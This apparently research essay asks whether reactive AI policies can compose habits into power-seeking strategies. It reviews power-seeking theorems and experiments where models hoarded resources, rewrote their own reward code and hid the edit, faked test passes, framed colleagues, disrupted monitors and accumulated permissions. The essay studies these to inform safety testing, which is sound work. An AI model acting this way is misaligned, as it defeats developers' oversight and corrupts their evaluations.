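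The theorem also has exceptions. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can do its job perfectly without such a model. Even a far-sighted agent may know almost nothing about very unlikely events, such as a rare fault that leaves an account unlocked. And an agent on an office network never sees the whole state of its environment, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. The result still suggests that even a reactive policy, if broadly capable, knows a good deal about how its world works. This makes composition more plausible, because a policy that has learned where each action leads is more likely to choose a useful next step.

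### Learning during an episode

A policy can also pick up new behaviour after training ends. Researchers at DeepMind trained networks with memory on problems like a row of slot machines, where a different machine paid best in each episode. After training, they stopped changing the numbers inside the networks, but the networks still tried several machines at the start of each episode and then stuck with the best one. The networks' memory of recent rewards guided their choices, much as updates to the networks had done in training.

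Demski thought this might be a serious problem. He suggested that training could favour an inner learning process when rewards are rare, or when updates to the network are too slow to keep up with a changing situation. To get faster feedback, that process might use its own measure of success, which might differ from the reward that the developers chose. He had previously considered such problems a "black swan event", but now thought they were fairly likely.

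Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the slot-machine result shouldn't surprise anyone. The best policy for that problem has to take past rewards into account, so any training method that works will produce a policy that does. He compared this to the way a program that plays the video game Pong has to use the ball's position. He thought the result gave almost no evidence that the network was searching internally. He didn't object to calling the behavior learning, and said he couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained with rewards that failed to learn in this sense.

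Shah seems right, because good behaviour alone rarely reveals how a network produces it. Another participant pointed to an experiment designed to distinguish simple learned responses from looking ahead, and the results seemed to favour looking ahead. But Shah's argument also implies that learning during an episode is common. Crows can learn a new way to get food while trying to get it, and a network with fixed weights can do something similar if it has memory.

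For example, an office agent might try to open a protected file in three ways, get two error messages and use the third method for the rest of the day. Training may never have rewarded that method. The agent could have found it by trial and error, without predicting that it would work or comparing the options internally, so it could still be reactive. A reactive policy could therefore find a useful step that never occurred in training and then repeat it. But its training still determines what it is likely to try, and it can't learn this way from mistakes that end the attempt.

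### Planning or composition?

If internal planning is common, few capable systems are reactive, so the arguments that habits stop at rewarded behaviour apply to few of the systems that matter most. Developers should then expect those systems to find some new strategies by working out what would succeed. If internal planning is rare, most new strategies must come from composition, with some help from trial and error. Long strategies would then be less likely, especially where the agent has not practised combining skills or where one mistake can end the attempt.

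The evidence so far suggests that real systems fall in between. Networks have learned to look ahead in puzzles and chess, where this clearly improves their results, but even the chess network often acts out of habit instead. Language models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning, but nobody has shown that they compare long courses of action in ordinary office work.

A little planning could also make composition much more effective. In the Countdown puzzles, models had trouble when the first step made sense only because of a later one. A policy that could look two or three steps ahead might find such a step and then use familiar habits for the rest. It would be hard to say whether this policy was reactive, but it could find strategies that it couldn't find with habits or short plans alone. But those strategies won't necessarily gain it power unless its training or environment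 favours ones that do.

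## Why would the new strategies be ones that gain power?

Composition can produce a huge number of sequences, most of which achieve nothing. An office agent that has practised 20 operations could perform them in 3.2 million sequences of five steps (20⁵), and only a few of these would end with the agent as an administrator. If all the sequences were equally likely, the agent would rarely gain power, so anyone who expects it to do so has to explain why a policy would favour those few. One explanation is that access and resources help with so many training tasks that gaining them becomes a habit. Another is that, according to a group of theorems, an agent does best under most goals by keeping its options open.

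### Useful subgoals can become habits

Suppose the office agent trains on 100 kinds of job. Wider access to files helps with 60 of them, because the agent doesn't have to stop at a locked folder, while changing the printer's paper size helps with only one. Training therefore strengthens requests for access in most kinds of job. Because the network uses the same weights for every job, the easiest rule to learn may be to request access at the start of any job. The agent would then do this in new jobs too, even when access doesn't help.

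This is one way Demski could be right that memorised strategies would include instrumental ones. A planner requests access because it predicts that access will help, whereas an agent with the habit requests it because access helped in the past. As long as new jobs resemble old ones, the two agents will behave much the same.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use a similar argument against sceptics who expect advanced AI to run on many competing habits instead of maximizing one goal. Their main reply is that a very capable system would learn to plan. But they add that training selects habits for their usefulness, so even a system that couldn't plan might have dangerous habits of gaining power. They concede that such a system may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, but say this still needs testing in complex environments.

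*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the related claim that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. In its example, a policy with an unintended goal behaves well because it predicts that its supervisors would penalize misbehaviour. It earns high rewards, which reinforce the unintended goal. When the policy detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly, perhaps in new ways. This policy has to predict how people will react, so the account fits planners much better than reactive policies.

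A habit of gaining access also matters for composition, because it gives the agent's other skills something to lead to. The pigeons pushed the box toward the banana only after they had learned to peck the banana for food. If administrator rights have often come before a reward, Q-learning will assign a high value to them and to anything that leads to them, such as a password the agent previously handled only for other reasons.

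All this depends on the training tasks. If developers give the agent all the access it needs before each job, training won't reward requests for more, and if requests take time, training will favour making them only when necessary. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers the objection that people seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, whereas AI systems have a different history. Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on any likeness to people. That reply works for a planner, which can discover for itself that power is useful. A reactive policy has only its training to go on, so the objection still applies to it unless training rewarded something similar to seeking power. Carlsmith also considers a stronger version of the objection, that it may not be very hard to train power-seeking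 out of a system if developers deliberately try, something that never happened in human evolution.

### Counting the places where an agent can end up

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what the best policies for many different rewards have in common, rather than what training rewards. In its main example, an agent at a junction has three possible moves. One shuts it down permanently. Another takes it to a room on the left with two spots, where it can stay in one spot or go back and forth between them. The third takes it to a room on the right, where it can stay in either of two spots. Once the agent leaves the junction, it can't return.

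They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could expect to collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. If the reward for each spot is a random number between 0 and 1, the results for a discount of 0.9 are as follows.

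| Where the agent is | What it can do next | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left room | Stay in one spot, or go back and forth | 0.59 |
| Right room | Stay in either spot | 0.67 |

A single random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. A second place to stay therefore raises the agent's power from 0.50 to 0.67.

To see why this affects behaviour, we can leave out the left room and distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among the three places where the agent can stay. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the place worth 3, which is shutdown in two of the six possible arrangements and a spot on the right in the other four. Turner and colleagues' proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a spot on the right makes going right best. So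 whatever the original rewards were, at least as many arrangements favour going right as favour shutting down. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single final state, while survival leaves thousands within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

This proof doesn't require the agent to plan. Its policies are tables that list one action for each state, so a reactive policy can qualify. But every action in the table has to be the best one, including the actions for states that training never reached. A planner could work out the best action when it reached such a state, whereas a reactive policy can only take whatever action its network produces there. Like the proof about world models, this one assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world.

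Future rewards must also count for the agent. With a discount factor of zero, only its next state matters, and if the rewards are random it is no more likely to go right than left. Rewarding each short job separately weakens a policy's incentive to keep its options open for later, though it may still learn to do so if this helps within a job.

### Decision rules that are not optimal

No trained system is optimal in every state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. In its example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. A decision rule takes a setting, such as a list of rewards, and produces a choice. The rule is retargetable from death to fruit if some fixed swap turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit. At least as many settings must then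 lead to fruit as to death. If there are n such swaps, and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to death.

A rule that picks the outcome with the highest reward is retargetable. Retargetable rules can also be much cruder, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1. A rule that always goes left is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

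Turner and Tadepalli apply the condition to the training process, not to the policy it produces. The test is whether developers who had chosen different rewards would have ended up with a policy that behaved differently. A finished reactive policy has fixed responses, like the rule that always goes left, but the training process that produced it can easily pass this test.

The difficulty is exploration, as Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most rewards for the final screen favour leaving. But DQN, an early neural-network version of Q-learning, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the item-collection rewards they consider. Its training is therefore not retargetable by changing the rewards for things outside the room, since those changes can't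 affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable because they explore more.

This limits how far the theorem applies to strategies that training never reinforced. If no training episode reached an outcome, changing the reward for that outcome has no effect, just as with DQN. The theorem applies most clearly to strategies that training discovers and then rewards. It could extend to others if rewards for familiar behaviour also shape what the policy does in new cases, as happened when rewards for some command sequences made others more likely. But someone would have to show that this influence is retargetable too, because the theorem assumes retargetability and doesn't prove it.

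The result also depends on whether an agent chooses by the rewards for moves or for outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and dies unless it goes down. If it chooses by the rewards for the moves, most settings lead it to pick one of the other four and die. If it chooses by the rewards for the rooms it could reach later, most settings lead it to go down and live. Turner and Tadepalli think an agent that responds only to moves is less worrying but also less useful. A policy that has only learned to type certain commands resembles that agent. Q-learning comes closer to choosing by outcomes, because the value it stores for each move depends on where the move leads.

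### Situations that training never reached

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend these results to behaviour after training. They considered every goal that would make an agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end. Training doesn't limit how a goal ranks situations that the agent never visited.

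In their proof, an agent in a new situation can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns its reward once, while a state that the agent can revisit earns its reward repeatedly. At a discount of 0.9, moving to such a state and staying there is worth ten times as much as a single visit. They then swap rewards to show that if the agent can revisit n states often enough, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals (90% for nine states).

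A reactive policy may not meet several of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, pursues it optimally in situations it has never seen, and is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. It also assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. This last assumption fits composition especially badly, because composition works by returning to familiar situations, as the pigeons did when they moved the box. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and call for work that relaxes them.

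Turner came to doubt that trained networks pick up goals in this way. In an online discussion of the proof, he pointed to a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much as Turner had predicted from what had accompanied reward in training. Most goals that fit the training would have had nothing to do with either, since they could reward anything in a new maze.

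One of the proof's authors replied that such motivations would probably still produce some power-seeking, because power also accompanies many rewards. Turner still thought power-seeking reasonably likely. But that reply relies on power being useful in training rather than on counting goals. For a reactive policy, this seems the better argument, because it requires only that access helped with past jobs.

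### Does the number of options predict behaviour?

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that predicting what an AI will do, even from his own theorems, always requires an assumption about how it selects among plans. He is responding to writers who think the danger lies in the set of possible plans, because most plans that achieved something very ambitious would be harmful. Even if safe plans were scarce, an honest system might reject a harmful plan and keep looking for a safe one.

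A commenter replied that counting is sometimes a good enough explanation. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open door, closing it will almost never leave more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A fast enough door could in principle produce such an arrangement, but ordinary doors don't. The comparison is fair for a process that ignores its results, but training takes them into account and makes some sequences millions of times more likely than others. We can therefore infer little about how often a policy will carry out a sequence that gains power from the number of such sequences.

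The usefulness of power would affect a system's behaviour much more directly if the system planned. Carlsmith expects systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and have problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default. A reactive policy does not plan, so the usefulness of power would have to influence its next action in some other way.

### Keeping options open and taking control

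An agent could prefer not to be shut down without trying to take over. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that no one has argued in detail that these tendencies would lead to catastrophe. The theorems also don't account for developers' efforts to choose good rewards.

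Thorstad also objects that these arguments imagine an agent clever enough to overcome all human resistance, yet model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning. The objection is stronger for reactive policies, which may really be that simple and so may struggle against determined opponents. It is weaker for smaller harms, such as an agent taking over an office network before anyone notices. In a related argument, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the theorems are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but an agent that repairs printers seldom has that chance.

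In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. Having more choices is not the same as having power in the ordinary sense. Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, an agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering resources first.

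Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that Gallow deals mostly with single decisions, whereas dangerous power-seeking would take several. For a series of decisions, Gallow describes two opposing biases. One favors a first step that keeps options open, because more plans begin with a step that can be continued in more ways. The other works against such plans, because they tend to leave more to chance. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

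A preference for each step doesn't guarantee a preference for the whole sequence. Turner and colleagues point out that the reward functions that make one state more powerful than another may not be the ones that give the expected result in a different comparison. If three-quarters of reward functions favour each of four steps, none may favour all four, because a different quarter could fail to favour each step. An optimal agent avoids this problem by choosing its path for where it ends, but a reactive policy needs something in each new situation to make the next step likely.

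Learned habits can add to an agent's power when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose an agent has learned to obtain a permission whenever lacking one causes an error. It has never learned to give permissions back, because training jobs were too short for that to matter. If 2% of jobs lead it to a new permission, after 1,000 jobs it will hold about 20 more than it started with. The agent never looks beyond the current job, yet over several months it becomes much more powerful.

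This sort of accumulation has limits that a planner's would not have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that extreme power would serve an open-ended goal, such as maximizing pleasure, better than moderate power would. The office agent has no such goal, so it will stop gaining permissions once it stops getting errors. It also has no reason to turn off the audit that would reveal its permissions, unless turning off audits helped with earlier jobs or the audit's logs fill a disk that the agent has learned to clear.

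## Have trained models done harmful things that training never rewarded?

Several trained systems have done wasteful, dishonest or destructive things that training never rewarded. What we can learn from these cases about reactive policies depends on what each system had practised and whether it reasoned before acting. The simplest case is a small network that collects keys.

### Keys without chests

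Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) turned Barnett's imagined agent, which hoards keys it has no use for, into a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents in randomly generated mazes that contained keys and chests. As Barnett had proposed, each chest needed a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of their keys were useless.

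In the test, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they repeated the training, but their main text doesn't report how often it happened or compare these agents with agents trained where keys were plentiful.

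These agents are good examples of reactive policies. Each was a feedforward network, which computes an action from the current screen in a single pass and carries no memory to the next step. Nobody checked whether the network looked ahead within that pass, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. But the agents' mistakes look like habit, because an agent that predicted where its moves would lead should have noticed that it couldn't reach the keys in the corner display.

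Another of their experiments supports this reading. In CoinRun, each level ended at a wall, and during training the coin was always there. A second network, used in training, estimated how valuable each situation was, and it rated standing at the wall highest. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through to the right every time. It had learned to run right, even though this now took it away from the place the second network rated highest.

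Collecting spare keys is a case of transfer, as it was in Barnett's thought experiment. The result confirms that a useful subgoal can become a habit that continues when it no longer helps. It doesn't show that a reactive policy can find a new strategy, because the agent only repeated a practised action more times than it needed to.

### Shields and needless questions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar hoarding, with better comparisons. The agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collected and losing one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected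 fewer apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 100- or 200-step episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

These agents differed only in the length of their training episodes, so the short episodes must have caused the hoarding. The office agent that never learned to give back its permissions had the same problem. A shield is a better analogue of power than a key because it protects the agent from whatever would stop it.

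A language model can similarly apply a habit where it isn't needed. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each one, the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was, even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. No reward was involved, since the model picked up the pattern from its prompt. An office agent that requested administrator rights at the start of every job, even when it didn't need them, would be making the same mistake with worse consequences.

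### An agent that follows the wrong guide

In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost some for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route after the partner left. Training never rewarded following the partner directly, although the agent was also trained to predict where the partner was.

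The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward. It did far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the trained agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did little harm.

This is also transfer, but the agent that followed the wrong partner just ended up with a bad score. It gained nothing that would help with other goals, while the agent that hoarded keys ended up with more resources than it needed. Most misapplied habits are probably more like following the wrong partner, since only a few habits involve gathering something useful.

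The spheres example also shows that a policy with memory and feedback won't necessarily correct itself during an episode. The agent could see its recent rewards and had the memory to use them, so it could in principle have responded to the losses by trying another order. It didn't, presumably because following had always worked in training.

### Habits that training hardly penalises

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can leave such a habit in place. It compares the goal that developers intend with a proxy, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. Suppose the two conflict in a share α of training levels, and the total reward for any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in levels where the goals agree and at most 1 in each level where they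 conflict, so its average score is within α of the best possible.

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. If it stops at any policy scoring within ε of the best, and the goals conflict in a fraction α ≤ ε of training levels, it may stop at a policy that ignores the intended goal completely. For example, this can happen if the goals conflict in 1% of training levels and training stops within 0.01 of the best score. If the goals then conflict in 90% of situations after deployment, and each conflict lowers the policy's score by at least 0.5, the policy will score at least 0.45 below the best possible on average.

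The theorem proves only that this can happen. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents much better at going to the coin, so a small share of conflicting levels is sometimes enough, at least when a network can easily learn the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for training that repeatedly selects the levels where the current policy falls furthest short. In their experiments, this approach reduced the problem but did not always remove it. The approach also requires developers to generate the conflicting situations and reward the right behaviour in them, which is hard if nobody has thought of the strategy a policy might use.

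### From flattery to altering a reward

Harming a developer's interests is a large step from hoarding keys. The best-known attempt to study that step is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which trained language models on a series of tasks, each allowing more serious cheating than the one before. The last task was only a test. The series ran as follows.

- The model answers a question after reading about the user's political views, and earns reward for agreeing with them.
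- It rates the user's bad poems, and earns reward for a generous score.
- It looks up a checklist for an expensive experiment and earns reward for reporting that the list is complete, although it isn't. A note in the file warns that the user will check.
- It does the same without the note. To avoid being caught, it must also edit the checklist.
- In the test, the user asks how many training episodes the model has completed. No file contains the answer, but the model can open the program that calculates its own reward and change it. To hide the change, it must also edit a second file that checks for tampering.

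Some trained models rewrote their reward, although no training task had involved this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that it happened in less than 1% of attempts. The behaviour continued after further training on honest behaviour in the earlier tasks and after harmlessness training.

The behaviour combines transfer and composition. Training had already rewarded looking through folders and making false reports, and the checklist tasks gave the models practice at doing both together. Changing a reward program and then disabling its safeguard was new. The models may have read about such tampering in their original training text, so imitation could have contributed. The models could reason in a private scratchpad before each command, so they were not reactive in the sense used here.

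In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the series on a small scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, replacing the political questions with philosophical ones. They let the model attempt a task many times, then trained it to reproduce the attempts that scored well. With this standard method, they never saw the model tamper with its reward. Two of the three runs stopped early because the model succeeded at the checklist task too rarely to supply enough training examples.

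They then changed how they collected the examples. After a low score, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve and tried again, up to five times in all. In the final test, it got only one attempt and no feedback. This time it tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely. Since only one run with the standard method finished the series, this is weak evidence that reflection made the difference.

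Untrained models provide the baseline.

| Untrained model | Attempts | Falsified the checklist (no warning note) | Altered its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10,240 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 256 | 1.1% | 0% |

A zero in this table is stronger evidence of a low rate for models that had more attempts. If an event never happens in n attempts, a rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible. That upper limit is 0.03% for GPT-4o mini but more than 1% for o1-mini, and the o1-mini limit is higher than the rate Uuk and colleagues report for the trained models.

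Reflection had a large effect even without training. Given repeated attempts, GPT-4o mini falsified the checklist in 2% of trials, and the strongest model did so in up to 97%. No untrained model that tried the reward task with reflection altered its reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that many of the models' written plans were not clearly deceptive. Sometimes a model tried to be helpful by completing the missing items, although the task instructions said it was too late to do so.

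Their method suggests one way a reactive policy might acquire a strategy it could never have found on its own. A system that deliberates finds the strategy during training, developers train a model to copy the successful attempts, and the model carries out the strategy immediately. But training would then have rewarded the strategy, so this would explain only where a habit came from. Altering the reward was different because it never appeared among the attempts the model copied.

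Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of this kind and rated the evidence for most of the dangerous tendencies they considered as "weakly plausible". This rating means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. Their main concern about the reward-tampering result was that the series of tasks was artificial. A company is unlikely to train a model on tasks that progress in order from flattery to fraud. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results.

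### From cheating at code to other misconduct

Later experiments used a more ordinary kind of cheating. Developers often reward a model when its program passes automatic tests, and the model may learn to fool the tests instead of writing a working program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments that the company actually uses, after making sure the models knew about the loopholes. Models that learned to cheat then also behaved badly in ways unrelated to passing tests. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent, with results including sabotage, help for malicious users and pretended agreement with developers' aims.

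In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download, because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks. They trained the models on programming-contest problems with three loopholes. One loophole let a program exit with a success code before the tests had run. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about them from about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts.

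Most models learned to cheat. The researchers then gave them six tests of misconduct, including one that let a model frame a colleague and one that let it disrupt a system monitoring it. The results below are for the models that had read the invented documents and learned to cheat.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
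| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Two things make the 65% less impressive. The researchers also put the same models through the same training with the loopholes closed, and the smaller model still drifted somewhat toward misconduct, so only the larger model's increase was clearly significant. The averages also depend heavily on a single test. In the first run, the chance of framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, and the figures imply scores of about zero on two of the six tests.

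OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, which are larger or differently trained than the other models, did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. They learned to when the prompt also described the loopholes, but the 120B model's average misconduct score went down.

Disrupting a monitor resembles disabling a test, so transfer could explain it, but framing a colleague has little in common with ending a program early. It's more likely that the model had learned such behaviour from text and that rewards for cheating made it more inclined to act like a dishonest character. If so, the strategy came from imitation. A reactive model could in principle do this too, since it wouldn't need to work out that framing someone would help.

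### Cheating that stayed narrow

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B with rewards alone, telling them nothing about loopholes. They used a wider range of coding tasks, in which no single trick was supposed to work everywhere. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS found a universal trick even in a task designed to resist them, replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

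The trained models also tried to cheat in some new environments, much more often than the untrained ones did. But they scored about zero on the six tests of misconduct that Anthropic had used, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitor, as it had before training. Repeatedly telling a model during training that cheating was evil, so that it had to disobey to earn its reward, did not change these scores.

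One of the new environments came close to testing for power-seeking, because a model could speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it was allowed. The model cheated more as its training elsewhere went on, but mostly in a way the researchers had not expected. It did long calculations in advance and reused the results while it was being timed. This raised its score without gaining it any processors, so learning to exploit a task need not lead a model to gather resources.

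In a maze task, a model could have searched its computer for the file that calculated its score. It often didn't look, but the few times it found the file, it exploited it successfully. The models generally tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to win rewards, though they acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced a model that cheats more persistently. The result is consistent with habits, and it suggests that failing to take the first step can keep a model from carrying out a strategy even when it could easily do the rest.

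*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) similarly found that exploits transferred to other settings, but only "in structured but limited ways". In four artificial games, each with its own loophole, models learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to claim that wrong answers were right, to copy text that an automatic scorer favoured, and to change a score they had access to. Training rewarded these exploits directly. The models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, which would make the cheating easy to miss.

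### Learning misconduct from text

Some of these experiments test imitation more directly. Golechha and colleagues measured misconduct after their models had read the invented documents, which described how to cheat on programming tests, but before any training with rewards. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B scored significantly higher for misconduct than their original versions, but the two smaller models did not. Reading the documents was therefore enough to change the behaviour of two of the four models. Anthropic's researchers had found no such rise.

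The same models were generally no more inclined to cheat on the coding tasks unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. Knowing about a strategy evidently doesn't mean a model will carry it out unprompted. The Olmo models learned to cheat because later rewards reinforced cheating once it had occurred.

Training a model to copy examples can have a stronger effect than having it read descriptions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and other models to reproduce insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful advice and said that people should be enslaved, although none of the examples said anything like that. Yudelson and Ivanov produced similar effects in Kimi and GPT-OSS with this method, so their own null result is less likely to be due to something peculiar to those two models. It seems to matter whether a model learns from rewards for its own attempts or from examples someone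 else chose.

But the examples matter as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, such as skipping a test or writing in the expected answer. This model scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misconduct, as did a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat. However, the cheating GPT-4o showed more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona". So learning to cheat may have moved the model slightly toward wider misconduct without raising its score.

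The ICML paper also reports that exploits can pass from one model to another. When a student model learned to copy a teacher that had been rewarded for cheating, the student cheated too, though it was never rewarded for cheating. In several cases, this copied cheating was easier to remove than cheating learned from rewards. A developer who trains a fast, reactive model to copy a slower one that reasons could unintentionally pass on a strategy that took the teacher a lot of reasoning to find.

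### What happens without written reasoning

The cheating version of GPT-4o is among the closest of these language models to a reactive policy, because GPT-4o normally answers without reasoning in writing first. It showed no wider misconduct on the main measure. But the models that copied insecure code did show wider misconduct, and GPT-4o was among those most affected. Reactive models can evidently pick up bad behaviour that their examples never contained. However, answering a question badly takes one step, and we can't tell from these results whether such a model would carry out a multi-step strategy on a computer.

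In some training runs, Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. With the penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. It also showed less misconduct elsewhere than in runs where its reasoning openly discussed the cheat. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised the cheat in the penalised runs and so learned nothing more general from it.

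If that's right, models that cheat out of habit are less likely to misbehave in other ways than models that cheat deliberately, and reactive policies would be less prone to wider misconduct. But the penalty could have reduced misconduct by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It also didn't reduce misconduct in a smaller model, whose average misconduct score was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, allow only one to reason in writing before it acts, and compare how they behave on other tasks.

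### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests whether a policy that has been shown not to plan, and whose training is fully recorded, will gain power through a multi-step strategy that training never rewarded. The key-collecting agents come closest to being reactive, but they only repeated one action they had practised in training, and nobody examined their networks for planning. Bush and colleagues did examine a network and found that it planned. Language models are trained on so much text that it is very hard to rule out imitation.

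Such an experiment would need only a small simulated office. An agent could learn to find passwords, log in to accounts and edit permissions in separate jobs, with no text to imitate. It might still stumble on the full sequence while exploring, as the box-moving agents may have done. The researchers could check each episode as it ended and exclude any that contained the sequence from training, so that the strategy was never reinforced.

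Researchers could check the agent for planning with the methods that worked on the Sokoban agent. Finding no planning wouldn't prove that the agent was reactive, but it would be much better evidence than a description of the network's design.

The rate would also need to be compared with chance and with a second group of agents. If an agent takes each of three steps 10% of the time when the situation for that step comes up, it should complete all three by chance in about one in 1,000 episodes. A rate of one in 20 would mean that something was linking the steps. The second group could train on the same operations in jobs where administrator rights never led to a reward. If only the first group gained those rights unusually often, then most likely training had made the rights attractive and the agents' separate habits had combined into a way of getting them.

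## Could such strategies be found before deployment?

A company about to release an office agent can't record and control the agent's training as completely as researchers could in a small simulated office, but it can still review the training logs, test the agent and examine its network. How much these methods reveal depends on whether the agent would find a strategy through transfer, composition, imitation or invention.

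### Reviewing what training rewarded

The simplest check is to search the logs for rewarded episodes in which the agent gained administrator rights. This should find most cases of transfer, because in those cases the whole strategy was rewarded somewhere in training. If the agent earned full marks for taking over practice machines, the developer knows to test whether it also takes over office machines. The search has to cover the agent's actions as well as its scores, because a model's ordinary performance can improve while it learns to exploit a loophole. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* therefore recommends auditing training environments, reward mechanisms and the channels through which developers evaluate a model.

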